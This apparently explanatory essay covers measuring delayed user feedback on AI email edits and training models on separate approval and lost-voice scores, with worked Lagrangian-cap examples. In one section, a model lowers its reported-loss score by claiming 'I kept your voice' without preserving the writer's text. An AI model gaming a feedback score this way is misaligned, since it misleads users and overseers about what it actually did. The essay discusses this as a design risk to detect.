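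Training on real outcomes avoids the need for a simulator. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to make predictions using only information available by the prediction date, then scores each prediction against the actual outcome. This works for questions with a clear result, but finding out whether an email felt like the writer's own requires asking the writer.

### Noise or a change of mind

People sometimes change an answer even when they have learned nothing new. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, 6 to 20% of answers to a repeated case differed from the person's usual answer. The rate was higher for cases with more competing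 considerations.

Two ratings of one output will disagree more often than that. If someone gives their less usual answer 20% of the time at random, the chance that two answers differ is

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

At 6%, it is about 11%. A company could therefore find that a quarter of its users seemed to have changed their minds about an email when only their attention had changed.

Keswani and colleagues found signs of both noise and real change. They fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered most to them. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. The researchers conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and that people also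 need to give their reasons.

A company can at least estimate how much of the change in ratings is noise by asking a random group to rate the same output again on the same day, before it has had any consequences. Suppose 15% of this group change their answer, compared with 25% of those asked two days after sending the email. Roughly 10 of the 25 percentage points then reflect something other than noise.

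### Errors in the later answer

Knowing how a decision turned out affects how people judge it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions to 20 students, including one to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the same decisions an average of 0.70 points higher, on a scale from −3 to 3, when the patient did well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people and found gaps of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said the outcome shouldn't count showed a gap of 0.64, so telling raters to ignore the outcome is not enough.

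The outcome can still be fair evidence because, as Baron and Hershey point out, it may reveal something the judge didn't know. A cold reply may show a writer that their email was cold, though the recipient may just have had a bad day. The company should ask how things turned out in a separate question. If it also assigns two versions of the editing model at random, bad luck will affect both about equally, so luck can't explain a clear difference between their delayed ratings.

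Showing people their first rating might also reduce the bias, because many of Baron and Hershey's students remembered their answer to an earlier, matching case and repeated it. But this could hide real changes of mind, so it is better to show the first rating only after the person has given the second.

People tend to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end, as in the cold-water experiment. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that people's memory of a demanding mental task depended on the peak, end and average effort, but not on the total. In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, the average of peak and end accounted for 57.9% of the variation in how people remembered feeling during a short session with a word-learning app. A user asked about the past month of AI help may therefore think mainly of one very bad result and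 the most recent one.

*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the effect weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, and a study of ordinary days in which people largely ignored the endings. To reduce the problem, a company can ask about one email and show the draft and the edit next to the question. To assess a whole month, it should average several short ratings collected during that month instead of relying on one at the end.

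People's standards of comparison can also shift. After months of polished drafts, a writer may find their old emails clumsy and no longer count the change as a loss. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Their views of its usefulness and competence depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. The researchers could tell only because one group used an unpersonalized chatbot on the same schedule. A company needs a similar comparison group. It can also have people rate the same old email each time. If the rating changes, their standard has probably shifted.

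People may get used to a loss. Kirk and colleagues found that people get used to a pleasant feature within weeks. Users initially rated a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with them 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than one designed to avoid doing so, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Ratings of helpfulness stayed steady. Kirk and colleagues did not study the loss of a writing voice, but if people adapt to that too, their reports of the loss will fade whether or not the text has improved.

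Getting used to a loss isn't necessarily a mistake, since the loss may have stopped mattering. The company should keep the person's early report and occasionally show them a recent email next to one they wrote before using AI. If they see the difference and still don't mind, they have probably accepted it. If the loss is of a skill, they would need to try a task without AI to see the difference.

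If disappointed users drop out, delayed ratings will look better than they should. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users (37.1%) answered the second survey about a year later. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of participants over two to three weeks. Frequent sessions can also drive people away. In the kidney study, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions.

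People are more likely to return for the second rating if the gap is short, the questions are few and they are paid. Akbulut and colleagues sent three reminders for each session and paid a $4 bonus for completing all five. The company should also compare the first ratings of people who returned with those of people who didn't. *Living with AI Companions* uses a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results for it. The correction works best when something affects whether people return but not what they answer. A company can arrange this by sending an extra reminder to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

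### A schedule for a deployed product

An email tool could choose a random sample of edits and follow up with the people who requested them. The sample should include people who gave low first ratings and people who have since stopped using the tool. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 participants who returned no longer used chatbots, and a pop-up inside the product would have missed them.

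| When | Whom to ask | What the answers show |
|---|---|---|
| Before sending | Everyone in the sample | First approval and reported loss |
| Later the same day, before any reply | A random third | How much answers vary by chance |
| Two days after sending | Another third | Regret, lost voice and unwanted changes |
| Three weeks after sending | The remaining third | Slower consequences and adaptation |
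| Every three months, after a short task without AI | A separate group of volunteers | Reported and measured loss of skill |

Asking after two days is close to the average gap in the BITE study. Waiting three weeks gives people time to act on advice, and most should still be willing to answer. The tool can detect when someone sends an email, so it doesn't need BITE's word matching. It should ask everyone at the set time, whatever reply they received, because asking only after complaints would exaggerate regret. The first question should be whether they used the edit. If the company wants to look at the reply, it should ask for permission each time, as BITE does for browsing history.

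Each person would get only one follow-up per edit, and no more than one every three months, so that the questions don't become a nuisance or train people to look for faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in changed answers from 20% on the same day to 30% later, each third needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.10² ≈ 290 people.

If only 37% respond, the company has to invite about 780 per third.

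When the two ratings disagree, the company should keep both, show them to the user and ask what changed.

| The user's reason | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| "I noticed something in the text" | Use the second answer for that feature of the text, and keep the first as a record of what users overlook |
| "It turned out better or worse than I expected" | Store the outcome separately, and check whether other users report the same fault in similar edits |
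| "I care about different things now" | Keep both answers with their dates, offer to change the user's settings, and ask again in a few months |
| "I'm not sure" | Treat the change as noise unless the same shift appears in many users |

People can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who got a rude reply may look at the email again, find a stiff phrase and blame it for the reply. The company shouldn't rebuild its product around one such explanation. But if it has assigned two editing models at random and one model's ratings fall much further after two days, it has good reason to prefer the other, even if few users can explain why they lowered their ratings.

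## Training a model on both answers

Training needs one number for each output, so a company that asks users about both approval and loss has to combine the two answers at some point. In the table, r is an edit's approval score, c is its loss score, and E is the average over many requests.

| Option | What training maximizes | Who settles the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| One blended score, s | E[s], where each rater gives a single verdict on approval and loss together | Each rater, privately |
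| A weighted penalty | E[r − w × c] | The company, by choosing the weight w |
| A cap | E[r], as long as E[c] is no more than k | The company, by choosing the cap k |

The blended score is the cheapest option, but as with the thumbs-up, the company can't separate the two reactions or change the balance later.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced separate scores for a different conflict, the one between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers compared each pair of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness answers and a "cost model" on the harm answers.

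The crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful but improved much less in harmlessness. Agreement matters less when writers report losing their voice, since two writers can truthfully disagree about the same edit. Separate questions may still be easier for them to answer than one overall question.

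Comparisons alone aren't enough to enforce a cap on loss, because they show which of two edits removes more of a writer's style but not whether either removes an acceptable amount. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers also label each reply as safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to put the boundary between the two at zero. A loss question with "none" among its answers provides the same kind of boundary. It also records the loss when both edits flatten a style equally, which a comparison would miss.

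### A full rewrite against a light edit

Suppose an email tool can either rewrite a draft completely or edit it lightly. Of the users who see both, 60% prefer the rewrite. When asked about losses, 55% report one from the rewrite and 15% report one from the light edit. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the rewrite leads on approval by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. If c is the share of users who report a loss, the rewrite's lead after the penalty is

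0.41 − w × (0.55 − 0.15) = 0.41 − 0.40w

The light edit scores higher when the weight w is above 0.41 / 0.40, or about 1.0. At that weight, a loss that every user reports would cancel an approval lead of 1, which an edit has when 73% of people prefer it.

A weight of 1.0 can only be interpreted alongside the scale of the loss estimate it multiplies. A cost model like the one in *Safe RLHF* would give the logarithm of the odds that a user reports a loss, instead of the share of users who report one. The gap between the two edits would then be 1.94, and the light edit would win at a weight of only 0.21. A company that copies a weight from another system without checking the scale could make the penalty several times too strong or too weak.

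The threshold is also uncertain. If the 60% comes from 100 users, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and the threshold could be anywhere from almost zero to 2.1. With 1,000 users, the threshold would still range from 0.7 to 1.3, even if the loss figures were exact.

### How a cap sets the weight

Few people could say whether w should be 0.8 or 1.2. A cap lets the company state its aim in a more familiar unit, for example that no more than 25% of edits should lead to a reported loss. Training then has to find the weight that achieves this. Mathematicians call such a weight a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and the quantity to maximize becomes

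E[r] − λ × (E[c] − k)

The search for λ works as follows.

1. Start with λ = 0, so that only approval counts.
2. Let the model adjust, then measure how many edits lead to a reported loss.
3. If the share is above the cap, raise λ. If it is below the cap, lower λ, but never below zero.
4. Repeat until the share reaches the cap. If the share is under the cap even at λ = 0, the cap has no effect.

Take the email tool again, with a cap of 25%. Assume that it starts out choosing the two kinds of edit equally often, and that the usual penalty for drifting from this starting point has a strength of 0.1. The share of emails it rewrites, p, is then

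p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.405 − 0.40λ) / 0.1))

and the share that leads to a reported loss is 0.15 + 0.40p.

| λ | Emails rewritten | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 54% |
| 1 | 51% | 36% |
| 1.29 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% |

The search stops at λ = 1.29. Economists call this number a shadow price. It measures how much the best achievable score falls as the cap gets stricter, so lowering the cap from 25% to 24% would lower the score by about 0.013. A company can compare λ with what users themselves would give up to avoid the loss. If λ is much higher, the cap is too strict.

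Dai and colleagues adjusted λ continually while they trained a small chatbot. Over three rounds, the share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the replies more helpful. They compared this method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjusted λ. But the seven weights were far apart, so a fixed weight between them might have done as well.

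### Later versions

A company can also apply the penalty without retraining. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate λ from a small set of prompts with several replies to each. In their setup, raising λ never raises the average cost, so they can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range. An unchanged model then writes several replies to each new prompt, and the system picks the one with the highest r − λc. In their tests, smaller values of λ let the cost exceed the cap, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

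In the same study, GPT-4o-mini served as an AI judge, and its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73 across the methods tested, compared with 0.13 for two separately trained scoring models. The judge seems to have merged both qualities into a general impression. A company that asked an AI judge to estimate approval and lost voice might likewise get nearly the same score for both.

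Two other successors changed the constraint itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a formal guarantee, which the original method lacks, that the trained model stays under the cap with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjusting multiplier with a fixed penalty.

An average still doesn't show who bears the loss. Dai and colleagues first defined their goal as a limit on every reply, but switched to limiting the average because the stricter version was too hard to train. With an average of 25%, the email tool could cause a loss in 5% of work emails and 90% of letters to family, if those letters made up just under a quarter of the total. Separate limits for different kinds of writing would prevent this.

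The cost in all these systems is harmful content, which paid raters can judge more easily than someone else's lost voice.

### A limit on later regret

A cap on reported loss treats a loss that someone gladly accepts like one they resent. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a constraint that would separate them. They call it reflective endorsement and write it as

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

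Here τ is everything that happened between the person and the AI over a period, and θ_T is what the person wants at the end of it. D measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back, and it must not exceed the tolerance ε. D is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. A writer who looks back on a year of polished emails and would do the same again passes the test, even if they reported a loss of voice every week, but one who wishes the tool had only fixed their spelling might fail it.

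This comes closer than a cap to what the company wants to know, but Kanwal and Tran only sketch it and report no experiment. They don't say how to determine D, which parts of the past count as changeable, how large ε should be, or when to ask. They also don't say what to do when a person looking back has conflicting wishes, for example when someone enjoys the saved time but no longer feels like a writer.

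Looking back has another weakness, because the AI may have changed what the person wants. A tool could pass by getting people used to its style until they no longer want their own. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a second constraint, which limits how far a person's preferences may move compared with a baseline, such as a period with little AI involvement. They also leave the choice of baseline open, though it would decide many cases. A writer whose taste changed after a year with a good human editor may have learned something, and it would be odd to forbid an AI from having the same effect.

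### Few users answer the loss question

A loss score can be badly wrong if the people who report losses aren't typical. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma et al.) cites workplace research that found people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefits to outweigh the effort. Users with a complaint have more to gain from answering than users without one.

Suppose users who feel a loss are three times as likely to answer. The 55% and 15% in the example would then correspond to true shares of 29% and 5.6%. With those shares, the light edit scores higher only if the weight exceeds 0.41 / 0.234, or about 1.75. A company that had chosen a weight of 1.2 would switch everyone to light edits by mistake. The reported shares can also be too low, if the users who lost the most have stopped using the tool.

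A company can test whether the answers are representative by sending reminders or a small payment to a random group of users. If the share reporting a loss falls as more people answer, the original answers exaggerated the problem. The drafts provide an independent check, because the tool has the text from before and after every edit, including edits that nobody rated. If the people who answered had much larger edits than those who didn't, the company should give more weight to answers about small edits or collect new answers from a random sample.

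### People feel like authors, but the edits don't shrink

Training on the loss score lowers the loss that people report. A model could achieve this by preserving more of the writer's text. It could also lower the score without doing so, by adding "I kept your voice" to each edit, or by letting the writer choose between two greetings and then rewriting everything else.

*Who Owns the Text?* shows that people can feel more ownership of a text even when AI wrote more of it, though the AI in the study wasn't trained to produce this effect. The 176 participants wrote a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions. For half of them, GPT-4o first analyzed a sample of their writing and matched its suggestions to their style. This half scored 0.43 points higher than the others on a seven-point ownership scale, and the AI's share of their text was about five percentage points higher.

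This result isn't necessarily bad, because suggestions in the writer's own style may take away less of their voice, and people may accept more of them for that reason. But if the loss in question is lack of practice, writers feel better while losing slightly more of it.

A company should be suspicious when users report less loss but the chatbot's edits stay the same size or grow. To find out why, it can show a random half of users the edited text alone and the other half the text with the chatbot's comments. If only the second group reports less loss, the comments are responsible. If both groups do, the edits have probably improved, perhaps by matching the writer's style better.

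The size of an edit is only a rough check on whether a writer's voice was lost, so a friend of the writer could also try to identify which of several unlabeled texts the writer wrote alone. The check for lost skill is to have the person do a task without AI.

The company should keep these checks out of the training score, because a model rewarded for small edits can learn to leave spelling mistakes alone. Before training, the company can also test r − λc with the best-of-N method used on Claude's preference model. It would pick the highest-scoring edit from larger and larger sets of candidates and check whether the edits with low predicted loss preserve more of the draft.

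### The cap blocks help that people want

The cap limits full rewrites to 25% of emails, but 60% of users prefer them. Even if every rewrite goes to someone who wants it, at least 35% of users get a lighter edit than they would have chosen. These users may include people writing in their second language, who use the tool because it offers full rewrites.

The company will see this when people repeat the request, add "no, rewrite all of it", or paste the draft into another product. Satisfaction may fall too, but the drop can take longer to appear because a light edit is still better than none.

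To check whether the cap is too strict, the company can suspend it for a random sample of users, show them both versions with the changes highlighted, and ask them to choose. If most of those who reported a loss from a rewrite still choose a rewrite, the cap is blocking something they want even though they understand the loss. The company can then count only the losses people would avoid if they could, or exempt explicit requests for a rewrite from the cap.

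### Who sets the weight

With any weight above 1.0, the tool in the example gives everyone a light edit, although most users prefer the rewrite. The company has then overruled those users on how to write their own emails. This is paternalism, and it is hidden from users, who see only the light edit and don't know that the model was trained not to give them the rewrite. A warning would at least leave the choice to them.

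The company asked users whether they had lost something, and 55% reported a loss. Using their answers in training therefore doesn't impose the company's own judgment that voice matters. Training on approval alone isn't neutral either, because it gives the reports of loss a weight of zero.

Reporting a loss isn't the same as asking the model to avoid it. A runner who reports sore legs after a marathon may still want to run another. Some of the 60% who chose the rewrite probably noticed what it did to their style and chose it anyway. They already weighed the loss when they chose, so subtracting it would count it twice.

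The dispute therefore depends on what people would choose if they noticed the loss. A penalty overrides their choice if they would still take the rewrite, but gives them what they want if they would switch to the light edit. Suppose 30 of the 55 people who report a loss from the rewrite would accept it knowingly, as would 10 of the 15 who report one from the light edit. That leaves 25% with an unaccepted loss from the rewrite and 5% from the light edit, so the light edit scores higher only if the penalty's weight is above 0.41 / 0.20, or about 2.0. The answers to follow-up questions about whether people accept a loss can change the outcome as much as the weight does.

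How heavily training should penalize a loss also depends on the kind of loss. Someone who asks for a grammar fix has not asked for a change of meaning, so a heavy penalty on unwanted changes of meaning does not override their wishes. A heavy penalty on loss of voice could, because many people want less of their own voice in a letter to the tax office. A hidden penalty on complete answers, meant to protect users' skills, would be hard to defend because the company can openly warn users and offer hints instead.

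Individual settings remove much of the conflict over voice. With separate scores, each user can have their own weight, and a company might be able to apply it without training a new model for each person by using the method of Chittepu and colleagues. Users could choose "fix mistakes only", "keep my voice" or "rewrite freely" without seeing a number, and could choose differently for work and family.

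Settings don't remove the company's influence, because many users will never change the default. The company also has an interest in giving the reported loss a low weight if polished rewrites sell more subscriptions. A better default would come from a random sample of users who had seen both versions and thought about the difference, and the company should publish how it chose the default. Settings also can't help people who feel pressure to match their colleagues' polished emails, since they would sincerely choose "rewrite freely".

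### What developers say about reliance and autonomy

Anthropic addresses this problem most directly in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document it uses in training. The document calls reliance on Claude acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection." For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities.

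The same document tells Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. It also covers a case similar to the grammar fix, in which a user asks for help with the flow of an essay. That user probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would go too far.

The phrase "on reflection" sets the right test, but Claude usually has to guess the result, because most people who ask for an edit have never said whether they want to keep their voice or their skill. Training data that contain only approval are little help with that guess.

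OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, emphasizes the user's instructions. It aims to "maximize users' autonomy" within the limits of safety, and makes as many rules as possible into defaults that users can override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic." Users can override some of these defaults implicitly, through context or past behavior. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" and wants its models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue the benefit of humanity on their own judgment.

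Both approaches would let a user have the full rewrite they asked for. They could differ when someone keeps asking for help they would regret on reflection. Even then the difference may be small, since Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice its concerns about a request and then respect the user's wishes. A setting such as "keep my voice" would fit either document, because the user has chosen it and can change it.

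### Changing the interface instead of the model

A company can reduce some losses without changing the model, which also helps firms that build products on another company's model. In *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 students revised essays in Microsoft Word with feedback from GPT-4o. Each student used both a chat window and comments attached to particular passages.

When the task was to fix grammar, word choice and style, students changed 22.5% of the document with the chat and 6.8% with the comments. They pasted about 199 words at a time from the chat, compared with 35 from the comments. One student described copying the whole revised essay from the chat, but said that with the comments, "I had to actually think about changes I wanted to apply." Students reported more control and ownership with the comments, but also more effort.

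When the task was to improve structure and argument, the formats didn't differ significantly in how much of the document changed. The students were also revising strangers' essays, so their sense of ownership was about the revision, not their own voice. The smaller edits are the more useful result here because they show that the same model can leave more of a draft intact when people have to consider one change at a time.

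*Who Owns the Text?* shows the limits of this approach. The AI editor it tested offered help only when writers asked, one sentence at a time, in gray text they had to accept. Writers' sense of ownership was still 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for an email written without AI, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter, where the AI acted as a writing coach. Matching the writer's style recovered roughly half of that loss. But people may feel more attached to an email than to an invented proposal, and every assisted task used the same request-and-accept design, so the study can't show how much that design helped.

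| Interface change | Loss it may reduce | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Help only on request, one sentence at a time | Voice, and perhaps practice | Slow for people who want a whole draft |
| Comments attached to passages | Unwanted changes in small edits | More effort, and no clear effect on the size of larger revisions |
| Suggestions in the writer's style | Voice | Requires writing samples, and people may accept more AI text |
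| A "hold my voice" setting or a "rephrase in my voice" button | Voice | *Who Owns the Text?* proposes both but tested neither |
| A running count of how much text came from the AI | Unnoticed reliance | Also an untested proposal, and the count doesn't show whether the meaning changed |

Many people use AI to avoid effort, so a company that forced everyone to review changes one by one would be paternalistic in a different way. It could instead make one-by-one review the default for personal letters and offer a full rewrite with one click.

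Presenting edits as separate suggestions also improves the training data. If a writer accepts nine corrections and rejects the one that removed a joke, the company learns which change they minded without asking them to fill in a form. The company could train the loss score on such rejections, provided it checks how often people click "accept all" without reading.
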